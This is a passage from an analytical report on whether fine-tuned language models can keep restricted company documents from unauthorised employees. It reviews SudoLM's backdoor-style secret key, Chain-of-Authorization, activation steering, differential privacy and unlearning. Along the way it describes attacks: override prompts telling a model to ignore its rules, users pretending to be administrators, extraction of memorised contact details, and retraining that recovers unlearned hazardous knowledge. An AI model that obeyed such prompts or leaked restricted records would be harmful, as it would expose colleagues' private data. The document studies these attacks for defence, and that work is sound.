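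None of these studies documents a real case in which an employee obtained a colleague's restricted information from a fine-tuned model's weights. The hospital records were real, but researchers carried out the attacks. How often such leaks happen is unknown, and the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that they are rare. If a model gives an employee a colleague's correct salary, the employee may not realise where the figure came from, and the company can't tell from the answer either. A company that did discover a leak would have good reasons to keep it quiet.

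### Why a low average rate is not enough

Suppose tests showed that users could extract a secret from only 0.1% of a company's restricted documents. A researcher comparing training methods might consider that an excellent result, but if the company had 10,000 such documents, users could extract secrets from about ten of them, possibly including the merger memo. An access control list is meant to stop Ben from reading a particular document, and a low average extraction rate doesn't guarantee that the contents of that document are safe from him.

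Averages can also hide very uneven risks. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 versions of each of several medical models, leaving out different patients each time. Overall, membership inference was barely better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost perfect. Those models classified scans and health records rather than generating text, so the figures don't carry over to language models. But the 20 favourite numbers show the same pattern in a language model.

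An attacker doesn't need a high success rate if they can tell which answers are right. In the Enron experiment, the probability a model assigned to its answer predicted well whether the phone number was correct, with an AUC of about 0.91. An attacker who could see those probabilities could discard most of the wrong numbers.

A model may still leak restricted material even if a test finds no leakage. Noor and colleagues extracted none of the 50 contact details that occurred once in Gemma-2-2B's training set. If 5.8% of such details could be extracted, a sample of 50 would still include none of them about one time in twenty (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). A larger sample would narrow the range of plausible rates, but only for the kinds of prompt the researchers tried.

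## Can a model be trained to check who is asking?

The company could keep its single model and train it to answer according to the user's credentials. Software around the model would supply the user's identity. Ben and Dev would still query the same weights, but the model would have learned to answer when Dev asks for a salary and to refuse when Ben does.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *SUDOLM* for training a model to check who is asking, because the alternatives have drawbacks. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse certain questions from everyone, including a doctor who asks about prescription drugs. A company could give each group of users its own model, but would then have to train and maintain all of them. It could also use a separate program to choose among one general model's answers. Because that model doesn't take the user's permissions into account, each answer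 may mix public and restricted knowledge, and the program may have to withhold them all even when public knowledge would have been enough. Li and colleagues, whose Chain-of-Authorization has the same aim, add that splitting a model into separately trained parts gets harder as permissions become more complex.

The approach would also solve much of the problem of changing permissions. A credential is part of the input, so an administrator can change it without retraining the model. When Ben moves to sales, the software stops passing on his engineering credential. If the model behaves as intended, it stops answering his questions about the engineering plan but keeps answering Chloe's.

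### A secret key in the system prompt

SudoLM is named after the Unix command sudo, which gives a user an administrator's powers. It trains a model to unlock restricted knowledge when a secret key appears in the system prompt, the text that comes before a user's messages and tells the model how to behave. The key is 10 randomly chosen tokens, so it is very unlikely to turn up in an ordinary question. Llama 2, one of the models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ different keys. Attackers use the same technique, called a backdoor, to plant triggers that change a model's behaviour.

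Each training example has a question, a preferred response and a rejected one. For a restricted question with the key, the preferred response is a full answer and the rejected one is a refusal. Without the key, the two change places. Public questions always get an answer. The training program then lowers this loss, known as direct preference optimisation:

L = −log σ( β log [f(y⁺ | k, x) / f₀(y⁺ | k, x)] − β log [f(y⁻ | k, x) / f₀(y⁻ | k, x)] )

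x is the question, k is the key, if any, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. f is the probability the model gives a response, and f₀ is the probability given by a copy of the model made before this training. The constant β controls how far the model may move from that copy, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training both fractions equal 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The formula does not remove salaries from the weights, and the examples with the key reward the model for keeping them.

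Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and on Llama 3, with 8 billion. In one test they locked all medical knowledge, using about 7,300 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum. The other test used TOFU, a set of 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on all 4,000 answers, then locked the 400 answers about 20 of the authors. This test is closer to the pay file case, because the models had learned the restricted facts through fine-tuning.

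With the key, the models answered almost as well as ones without a lock. Llama 3's answers about the locked authors scored 0.976 for overlap with the correct answers, against 0.983 after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers also tried 30 wrong keys of 5, 10 or 20 random tokens, and report that every model refused every restricted question. They conclude that only the exact key works, but random keys have almost nothing in common with the right one, and they did not try a key with nine correct tokens out of ten. The test suggests that blind guessing is very unlikely to work, but it doesn't show what someone could do with part of a leaked key.

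### What the scores hide

Liu and colleagues summarise access control with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's full answers that users were entitled to. Recall is the share of legitimate questions that received a full answer. On the invented authors, the three models scored between 97.06 and 98.97 out of 100, but a model with no access control, which answers every question from everyone, scores 95.24 on the same test. Legitimate questions greatly outnumber the others, so a model can score well while answering questions it should refuse.

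The results for two simple comparison models make it possible to work out how many refusals failed. The model that answers everything has a precision of 90.91%, which means that ten questions in every eleven deserved an answer. A model that refuses all restricted questions, even with the key, has a recall of 90%. Both figures fit a test with 4,000 questions to answer and 400 to refuse. The 4,000 would be the 3,600 questions about other authors plus the 400 restricted questions asked with the key, and the 400 to refuse would be the restricted questions asked without it. (The paper's text gives the split as 400 and 3,600, which fits neither figure.)

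Llama 2 7B had a recall of 97.43%, so it gave about 3,897 full answers to users with the key. Its precision was 98.26%, so it gave about 3,966 full answers in total, of which about 69 went to users without the key.

| Model | Reported F1 score | Unauthorised answers out of 400 (calculated) | Failure rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97.84 | 69 | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.97 | 5 | 1% |
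| Llama 3 8B | 97.06 | 43 | 11% |

These counts were calculated and don't appear in the paper, but they also reproduce the accuracy it reports for each model. Some of the 69 answers may have been wrong, since the test counted any detailed answer. Even so, the 69 answers are hard to reconcile with the key-guessing test, where the same models refused every time. For both results to hold, Llama 2 7B would have to be better at refusing people with a wrong key than people with no key. A nonsense string in the system prompt may make a refusal more likely, or the researchers may have judged refusals differently in the two tests. The models also seem to have had an advantage, because the researchers had trained them to refuse these same 400 questions, the complete set about the locked authors.

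In the medical test, the same calculation gives failure rates of only 0.75%, 0% and 0.5%. A model can probably recognise a medical question more easily than it can tell 20 particular authors from 180 others. A company would often need the model to make the harder kind of distinction, because the handbook, the plan and the pay file may all contain facts about the same employees.

SudoLM as tested has one fixed key and two levels of access, so if Dev's key unlocked the pay file, it would also unlock the merger memo. Liu and colleagues suggest using several keys in future work. They also warn about leaked keys. A leaked key would work for anyone until the company trained the model to accept a new one.

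### Writing out the check

Chain-of-Authorization replaces the secret key with permission labels, which needn't be secret because software writes them into the system prompt. Before answering, the model must write down which permission the question requires, which permission the user has, and whether they match. If Ben asks about Chloe's salary, the model should write that the question requires "pay", that Ben has "engineering", and that these don't match, and then refuse. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on examples of users with the right label, users with a wrong one, and members of the public with none.

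The researchers ran five tests. Two used exam-style questions whose answers had to come from the weights, two were reading tests with the restricted passages in the prompt, and one covered the use of software tools. The researchers then tried to break the lock on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security hazards whose answers had to come from the weights.

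When the user had the wrong label, the models answered at most 0.14% of these questions without an attack and at most 0.27% with one. The two larger models did equally well when the user had no label. But the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 6.54% of the questions from users with no label (about 48 of the 732 test questions), even without an attack. The rate rose to 9.12% when the prompt required an unusual style of answer.

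Li and colleagues counted any response containing "Sorry" as a refusal and everything else as a breach, which could bias these rates in either direction. A guess at a multiple-choice question counted as a breach whether or not it was right, while an apology followed by the right answer would have counted as a refusal.

They also ran their own version of SudoLM, which answered between 79% and 100% of the questions from users with the wrong label. This is weaker evidence against SudoLM than it looks, because their version used permission labels instead of a single secret key, and they trained it at a much lower learning rate than the other methods. The training run may also have failed, since on one model authorised users got only 24% on questions with four options, which is no better than guessing.

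A written check has the advantage that an administrator can read it afterwards, and it appears to control the answer. When the researchers inserted a false statement into the check, such as a claim that the labels didn't match, the refusal rate for permitted requests rose from 0% to 100%. The inserted statements they describe all led to refusals, but if the model follows its written conclusion this closely, a prompt that got it to write "match" for Ben would presumably make it reveal the salary.

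The model could also make that mistake without an attack, because it has to predict which permission each question requires. In the tests of knowledge held in the weights, the labels were subjects such as biology or chemistry. A company's questions are harder to label. For example, the answer to "What will change for Chloe next year?" could draw on the engineering plan, the pay file or the merger memo. Khalifa and colleagues met the same difficulty when they trained a model to name its sources.

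### Steering the model while it answers

Two methods from a group at the University of Science and Technology of China leave the model's weights alone. They change its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces recognisably different activations for users in different departments. Their method, AAAC, averages the activations from sample questions for each department and calls the result an anchor. If a new question's activations are close to the anchor for the user's department, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away it refuses. In between, AAAC moves the activation h:

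h′ = h + α(c − h) − β Σⱼ(cⱼ − h)

Here c is the anchor for the user's own department, and the cⱼ are the anchors for departments whose information she may not see. The constants α and β set how strongly AAAC pulls the activation towards c and pushes it away from the cⱼ. In the experiments they were 0.6 and 0.02. Real activations are long lists of numbers, but this example uses just one. If the engineering anchor is 2, the payroll anchor is 10 and Ben's question gives an activation of 6, then AAAC moves it to 6 + 0.6 × (2 − 6) − 0.02 × (10 − 6) = 3.52, much nearer to the engineering anchor.

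Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC on 11,000 synthetic questions for five departments. By their measure, terms restricted to other departments made up 0.5% to 0.9% of the output, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the system prompt stated the rules. But when users pretended to have a different role, 8.4% to 10.1% of the attacks succeeded. The test provides little evidence about how well AAAC would protect a pay file, because the models seem to have answered from general knowledge in their weights, with no confidential records there or in the prompt. Even with no rules, the measure of restricted terms was below 5%, so there was little leakage to prevent.

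*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic test in which the restricted material was in the prompt. The model received a medical record and a question, and the user's permission level determined which details it could reveal. At the lowest level it could reveal only that the patient had made a health-related visit, and at the highest it could give her name, telephone number and address. The method learns a small correction for each level. It reduces the model's activations to 32 numbers that vary with permissions, adjusts those numbers, and adds the resulting change back to the activations.

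| How the model received the rules | Llama 3.1 8B: responses that leaked | Qwen2.5-7B: responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| Permit (better of two versions) | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When attackers told Llama to ignore its rules or claimed to be administrators, it leaked forbidden information in 1.0% of cases with Permit and 14.0% with rules in the prompt. These are good results for a correction that adds about 0.002% more weights. But the test counted a leak only if the response repeated text from a forbidden field, so describing a 35-year-old patient as "in her mid-thirties" would not have counted.

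Since the record was in the prompt, ordinary software could have deleted the telephone number before the model received it, and then no request could have extracted it. Sun and colleagues reply that such filters work on whole documents or fields and have little control over how a model combines the information that remains. That is a fair argument for using Permit after a filter, but it doesn't apply to a telephone number that the filter could have removed.

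### Following a written policy

A company might instead give the model its access rules and expect it to apply them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with databases. The model received a question, a description of the database and a policy listing which tables and columns each user could read. It had to either write a query or refuse. The restricted data stayed in the database, outside the weights and the prompt, so the experiment tested only this decision.

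They compared three designs. In the first, GPT-4o-mini decided whether to grant access and wrote the query in a single step. In the second, it wrote the query, then checked it against the policy in a separate step. The third used a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The table shows the reported rates at which each design wrongly granted access. Short policies averaged about 2,700 characters and long ones about 22,700.

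| Design | Short policies | Medium policies | Long policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Query, then separate check | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The exact figures may be unreliable, because the F1 score reported for the fine-tuned model on long policies is higher than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible. Still, all three designs did worse with long policies than with short ones, and real companies tend to have long policies. The models tested were small or are now old, so current ones may well do better.

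The smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway. An evaluation that checks only for an apology would miss this, so the way Li and colleagues counted refusals is more of a concern. GPT-4o-mini also made the opposite mistake. In a separate test, it had to apply the rules of fictional organisations to requests that could be granted in full, in part or not at all. When it answered in a single step, its score for recognising requests that deserved full access was zero at the two harder levels.

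Klisura and colleagues graded the models' decisions against those of a short program that compared the tables and columns in each query with the user's permissions. This check could be deterministic because every column in a database has a name, unlike the salaries stored in a fine-tuned model's weights.

### How small failures add up

A learned check leaves the restricted knowledge in the model's weights. *No More, No Less* (2026) argues that rules about a model's output don't change its weights, and that giving the model less information in the prompt doesn't remove what it has learned. An attacker therefore needs only a prompt that makes an answer more probable than a refusal, and can keep trying.

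The earlier calculation for a reference monitor that fails 1% of the time also applies here. The chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) at the 0.5% failure rate calculated for Llama 3 in the medical test. The chance is 13% at 0.14%, the usual rate for Chain-of-Authorization against users with the wrong label, and 92% at Permit's 2.5% rate on Qwen2.5.

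Attempts to extract one particular fact are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. A model that always chooses the most probable next word will give the same response to the same prompt, so asking again achieves nothing. The average failure rate can also hide a question that the model always answers, so Ben might get Chloe's salary on his first attempt. But the calculation holds quite well for someone who asks a hundred different questions and would accept any secret. It also applies to employees with no bad intentions. If they ask 200 questions a week that touch on documents they are not allowed to read, a 0.5% failure rate means about one unauthorised answer a week.

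A company could respond by training the model on each successful attack. This would probably lower the failure rate for similar prompts, but the company wouldn't know which other attacks still worked. None of the papers on SudoLM, Chain-of-Authorization, AAAC or Permit tests whether the protection survives later training. In *Sleeping Secrets*, further fine-tuning made older material easier to extract, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

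More recent designs decide access without relying on the text of the prompt. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) distinguishes training a model to respond to a password from using a key to rearrange some of its weights, and other systems use a credential to select an adapter. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) assumes that an attacker controls the whole text of a request, and it stores the user's authorisation in a separate value that no prompt can change. These designs divide the weights, so they need a separate assessment.

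### A second layer

Researchers who work on learned checks often recommend using them alongside other access controls. Sun and colleagues write that Permit offers no formal guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls rather than replace them. Klisura and colleagues likewise recommend combining a model's awareness of permissions with external checks.

Training a model to respect permissions is useful as a second layer behind an ordinary filter. If an administrator puts the wrong name on an access control list, the filter will let a restricted document through, but the model may still refuse to discuss it. If each layer failed one time in a hundred and the failures were unrelated, both would fail together only one time in ten thousand. A trained model can also apply rules that are hard to program, such as letting a manager have a summary of a medical record without the details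 that identify the patient.

For documents in the prompt, a permission filter can provide the first layer of protection, with the learned refusal as the second. But if the company trains its model on the pay file and then lets Ben use the model, no filter stands between him and the weights, so the learned refusal is the only layer.

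## Can scrubbing, filtering, noise or unlearning restore the boundary?

A learned refusal leaves the salaries in the weights. The company could instead try to keep them out by removing sensitive details from its documents before training or adding noise during training. It could also try to make a trained model forget them, or scan the model's answers for them.

### Removing sensitive details before training

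A scrubbing program searches documents for personal data, such as names, telephone numbers and account numbers, and deletes it or replaces it with placeholders. This works very well for the details it finds, since a model can't memorise a telephone number it was never trained on. But a scrubber may miss a nickname or a number written out in words, and Bhatt and colleagues point out that scrubbing offers no formal guarantee.

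Deleting a name also doesn't always hide the person. If a line of the pay file now reads "NAME, payroll, 58,000", everyone at the company knows it describes Dev, because nobody else handles payroll.

The larger problem is that much of what a company restricts isn't personal data. Bhatt and colleagues mention internal policies, strategic plans and confidential messages within a department. A scrubber could delete every name from the merger memo, and the model would still learn that the company is planning a merger, at what price and by what date. To make the memo harmless, the company would have to delete nearly all of it, which amounts to leaving it out of the training set. That is safe, but then the model can't help Ana with the merger.

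### Scanning the answers

Companies already use data-loss prevention (DLP) software to scan outgoing emails and files, and they can also use it to scan a model's answers. It looks for patterns, such as the format of a credit card number, or applies rules that classify text as medical or financial. It is good at catching standard kinds of data in standard formats. But it can't determine which training document an answer came from, so a rule that blocks salaries would also block the pay scale in the handbook, which everyone may read, and the figures Dev needs for his work.

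A more ambitious filter could take account of who is asking by comparing each answer to Ben with a stored copy of the documents he may not read. This would stop the model from reciting the pay file to him, but not from telling him that Chloe earns "a bit over seventy thousand" when the file says 71,200. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) cites earlier research which found that filters of this kind mask memorisation without removing it. A filter can also leak information even when it works correctly, because if it blocks an answer only when the figure is right, a blocked answer confirms the figure.

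Other output-level methods add noise to what the model returns. In the Enron experiment, the model's probabilities helped distinguish correct telephone numbers from wrong ones. Noise would make those probabilities less useful to an attacker, but the model could still produce the correct number. Bhatt and colleagues also object that the noise often makes answers worse without reliably preventing leaks.

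### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. Let M be a training program that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

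Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely a result can become when the record changes, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. When δ is 0, changing the record can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1, and almost 3,000 times as likely if ε is 8.

If ε and δ were both 0, the record would have no effect on the model, as noninterference requires. But the definition covers every record, so the model would stay the same even if all of them were changed one after another, and it could learn nothing from the data. A useful model therefore needs an ε above 0 and some influence from each record.

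The usual training method, DP-SGD, changes the update rule in two ways. It clips each record's gradient to a maximum size, and it adds random noise to the sum:

θ′ = θ − η (Σᵢ clip(∇ℓ(dᵢ; θ)) + noise)

In the earlier example with one weight, the handbook had a gradient of −2 and the pay file had a gradient of −3. If each gradient is limited to a size of 1, both become −1, and the first step takes w to 0.2 instead of 0.5. Without the pay file, the step would take w to 0.1. If the noise typically moves w by about 0.1 in either direction, nobody can tell confidently from the final value whether the pay file was in the training data.

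In experiments, differentially private training works well against extraction. Noor and colleagues made 9,600 attempts to extract contact details from four models trained with an ε of 5, and none succeeded, even for details that occurred 50 times in the training data. But when Llama-3.2-1B was trained with clipping and no noise, they extracted every detail that occurred 50 times.

However, the noise also made the models less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.7% with clipping alone to 47.4% with noise added. Guessing would score about 33%. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell less, from 86.3% to 73.8%. *DP-SelFT* (2026) cites earlier work in which the noise affected only an adapter and the loss was smaller, at several points on a standard collection of language tests.

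A company that wants its model to know things may care less about general accuracy than about whether the model still learns facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI topics, mostly products and models too recent for it to know. When it then wrote articles on those topics, an automatic checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with an ε of 8. The original model had scored 32.9%, so the private one had apparently learned next to nothing about the topics. It filled the gaps in its knowledge with false statements.

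In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them even at that frequency. GPT-2 is small and old, so larger models may well do better, and the experiment tested only five facts at each frequency. But the results illustrate the basic difficulty that enough noise to keep the model from learning Chloe's salary hides it from Dev as well as Ben.

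### Secrets that are easy to guess

Differential privacy protects some secrets much better than others. Che and colleagues prove a limit on extraction that depends on how easily an attacker could have guessed the secret without the model. When δ is 0, the attacker's chance of success is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing without the model. They also show that no tighter limit holds in general.

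Suppose Ben knows that Chloe earns between 60,000 and 100,000, in whole thousands, and considers 40 figures equally likely. His blind guess has a 2.5% chance of being right, and a model trained with an ε of 1 could raise that to at most 6.8%. His chance of guessing a random ten-digit telephone number is one in ten billion, so even a much larger ε would leave him with almost no chance. The contact details in the experiment by Noor and colleagues were also hard to guess, so their result is less reassuring about salaries, and even less so about a question with only two possible answers, such as whether a merger is planned.

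### Ten related documents

The definition protects one record, but a company's secrets are usually spread over several. The merger might appear in the memo, the minutes of two meetings and several emails. A single document can also count as several records. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, defined a record as a passage of 512 tokens, so a 4,000-word memo would be about ten records.

A guarantee for one record still implies something about a group of them. Let D₀ be the training set with all k related records and D_k the set with all of them replaced. Replacing them one at a time takes k steps, and each step can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε. With δ at 0, multiplying the factors gives

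Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S]

Under this rule, called group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one document becomes kε for k related documents. With an ε of 1 and ten documents, the ratio can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For Chloe's salary, this raises the limit on Ben's chance of success to practically 100%, so the guarantee no longer protects it. The random telephone number would still be safe, because the limit would be 22,000 times one in ten billion, or about one in 450,000.

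To restore the original guarantee for the whole group, the company would have to train with an ε of 0.1 per document, which requires far more noise. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting large groups of documents this way makes the model perform too poorly to be useful.

Defenders of differential privacy can reply that this is a worst-case bound and that measured leakage is often far lower. In support of this, Noor and colleagues found that no extraction succeeded with an ε of 5 and 50 copies, even though the rule allows a ratio of e²⁵⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. Better mathematics can also tighten the bound. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) applies the rule to all the records of one person and notes that tighter limits are known for DP-SGD. Sometimes the improvement is small, though. Che and colleagues prove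 that a common bound on the memorisation of several copies is never quite reached. But for ten copies and an ε of 1, their exact formula lowers the limit only from 0.9999 to 0.993, on a scale where 1 means no protection.

Measured leakage also depends on the strength of the attack used to test for it. Marek and colleagues ran membership inference tests on Pythia-1B after fine-tuning it with an ε of 8. On two datasets unlike the model's original training data, a simple attack averaged an AUC of 0.51, no better than guessing. A stronger attack, which required training a second model on similar data, averaged 0.73 on the same models, and still averaged 0.61 with a stricter ε of 0.1. Ben probably couldn't carry out the stronger attack from a chat window, but a company that had tried only the simple one would have concluded that its model leaked nothing.

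The reply is therefore a good reason to expect little leakage in practice, and differential privacy is the only one of the four repairs with a mathematical guarantee. But the guarantee is about probabilities, and Jayaraman and colleagues use differential privacy as their example when they reject probabilistic solutions.

### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove something it learned. It does not help when only Ben loses access to a document, but companies might want it when everyone does, such as when a client withdraws permission to use its data or someone discovers that the merger memo went into the training set by mistake.

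*K-Bench* (2026) divides the methods into two families. One changes the weights, and the other leaves them alone and suppresses the knowledge while the model answers. Most weight-based methods use a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. A simple version trains on the loss

L = −ℓ(forget set) + α ℓ(retain set)

where α sets how much weight the retain set gets. The minus sign reverses normal training, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. Another well-known method, RMU, pushes the model's activations towards a random direction when it processes text from the forget set.

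The earlier example shows that reversing the training on a file doesn't restore the weights the model would have had without it. After two steps on the handbook and the pay file, w was 0.9, while training on the handbook alone would have taken it to 0.38. Reversed steps on the pay file take w from 0.9 to 0.69, then 0.46, then 0.20. The third step passes 0.38, and nothing in the method shows that this was the right value. The company could find that value only by training on the handbook alone, which would make unlearning unnecessary.

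### Does the knowledge come back?

A model that stops answering a question after unlearning may have lost the answer or may still store it in its weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test to find out which. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of historical events. Then they retrained it on four fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining couldn't have taught the model the remaining facts, so any that returned must still have been in the weights.

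For facts from the model's original training, retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy with every method Deeb and Roger tried. Unlearning worked better on random birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning, which is closer to the company's case. With two of the three methods, less than 35% returned, and some of that was probably guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining. With the third method, RMU, most of the accuracy returned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse, but they had only one such dataset. They also showed that fine-tuned facts can be hidden without being removed. When they stored birthdays in the first half of the model's layers and restricted unlearning to the second half, accuracy fell to 35%, then rose to 83% after retraining.

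In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with newer methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for RMU and for a combination that includes their own method. Guessing would get about 25%.

| Facts | Before unlearning | RMU | RMU, after retraining | New combination | New combination, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
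| Computer security hazards | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biological hazards | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to which part of the activations each method changes. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few directions that many facts share. Older methods mainly change those directions, so retraining on some facts restores the others. The new method concentrates on the remaining directions, which differ more from fact to fact. It comes close to real removal on this test and hardly affects general knowledge. But Xiao and colleagues tested it only on knowledge from the original training and warn that it may not withstand other ways of recovering knowledge, such as cleverly worded prompts.

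Other recent results are less encouraging. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three methods, including its own, and none withstood further training. Nearly all of the model's performance on questions about biological hazards returned after 200 steps. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ten unrelated examples were enough to restore most of what RMU had suppressed.

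Ben can't retrain the company's model, but he could write prompts by hand, and Deeb and Roger cite a study in which people used such prompts to recover knowledge from a model treated with RMU. The company's next update may also bring the knowledge back. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* offers a partial solution, in which whoever controls the weights can reapply the same unlearning change after each update. This takes little compute, but the company would have to remember to do it every time.

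### Starting again without the document

The company can avoid these doubts by going back to the model it had before fine-tuning and retraining it on everything except the document. This produces the model it would have had if the document had never existed, as noninterference requires, provided that no other file contains information from the document.

Researchers judge unlearning by comparison with a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measured how quickly models relearned facts about invented authors when trained on them again. Models unlearned with older methods recovered the facts rapidly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but still fell short of retraining. *BLADE* (2026) found that its own method and a rival both became less effective in a similar test. Some recovery is inevitable because these tests partly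 teach the facts again, but the comparison with a retrained model shows how much of it comes from knowledge left in the unlearned model.

Fine-tuning a model on a company's own documents is much cheaper than the model's original training, which may have cost millions. Researchers who study unlearning usually assume that retraining is too expensive, which is true for knowledge from the original training. But a company that needs to remove something from its fine-tuning data once or twice a year can probably afford to repeat the fine-tuning without it. Frequent removals are harder, and some designs handle them by dividing the training data in advance so that only one part of the model needs retraining.

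### The same model for everyone

Scrubbing, retraining, noise and unlearning all leave everyone with the same model, so the weights can't make Chloe's salary available to Dev while withholding it from Ben. An ordinary output filter also applies the same patterns to both users.

A company can make a filter depend on the user, or suppress knowledge only while the model is answering Ben. But the pay file is still in the weights, and the protection is again only probabilistic.

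## Can each group of users have a model or adapter of its own?

The company could give different employees different weights instead of repairing a model that everyone shares. If it trained a model for Ben on only the handbook and the engineering plan, no prompt could extract anything learned from the pay file, because that file would never have affected the model's weights. The company would then have to decide how many models to train, on which documents, and for whom.

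### Clearance for every document

Bhatt and colleagues' rule, which requires users to have clearance for every training document, can also determine which documents to train on. To build a model for Ana, Ben and Chloe, a developer trains it only on documents that all three may read. The finished model then gets an ACL like any other file, listing the people who appear on the ACL of every training document. A reference monitor can check that list before it passes a question to the model.

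This satisfies noninterference for the pay file. If Dev had never stored it, the company would have trained the same model on the same documents, and Ben would get the same answers, so nobody needs to measure how often the model leaks salaries. The protection depends on correct ACLs and on people keeping restricted information out of more widely shared files. If somebody pastes a salary table into the engineering plan, the model will learn it, but Ben could already have read it there. When an exchange involves several people, Bhatt and colleagues require all of them to have clearance for both the model and any retrieved documents.

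### Choosing the documents and the users

Bhatt and colleagues choose documents and users together by drawing the ACLs as a graph, with documents on one side and users and groups on the other. A line joins each document to everyone on its ACL. A biclique is a set of documents and a set of users in which every document is joined to every user. The company can safely train a model on the documents in a biclique and give its users access to the model, because each of them is allowed to read all of those documents.

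Most graphs contain many bicliques, and adding documents to a biclique usually means removing users from it. A model for the whole company can be trained only on documents everyone may read, which could exclude most of the useful ones, while a model trained on every document may have only one permitted user. Training a separate model for each person would avoid this trade-off, but Bhatt and colleagues consider that far too expensive for any company.

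If an administrator names the users, a program only has to go through the documents once and keep those whose ACL includes all of them. If she has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues look for the biclique with the most pairs of a user and a document that user may read. The number of pairs is the number of users times the number of documents. Finding this biclique is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast for every large graph.

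They therefore use a shortcut. For each distinct ACL, the program collects all the documents that everyone on it may read, then adds any other user who may read all of those documents. It discards results with too few users or documents and keeps the one with the most pairs. The four-document example has four ACLs to try.

| Starting ACL | Documents they may all read | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|
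| Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev | Handbook | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | Handbook, engineering plan | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Ana, Dev | Handbook, pay file | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Ana | All four | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The program chooses the model for Ana, Ben and Chloe, which covers 6 user-document pairs, the most any single model can cover in this case. A model trained on all four documents would cover only 4, because only Ana may use it. The company's permission table has ten "may read" entries, so the chosen model leaves four permissions unused. Dev gets no model, and Ana's model was not trained on the pay or merger documents, although she may read both.

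The shortcut can miss the best answer. Suppose there are three project files, and each lists Ana, Ben and a different outside reviewer. Training on one file for the three people in its ACL gives 3 document-reader pairs. Training on all three files for Ana and Ben would give 6, but no ACL lists only those two, so the program never tries that option. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because most companies use a few sets of users to control access to a great many documents.

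Counting pairs can also let secret documents affect people who aren't allowed to read them. If Ana wrote three more memos for herself alone, the count in the last row of the table would rise to 7 pairs, and the program would take the model away from Ben and Chloe. They could infer that something had changed among files they can't see. Requiring at least two users would prevent this in the example, and naming the users in advance prevents it in general.

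Microsoft offers a first version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its fine-tuning service for large companies. Bhatt and colleagues don't report what share of a customer's staff or documents such a model usually covers.

### Adapters instead of whole models

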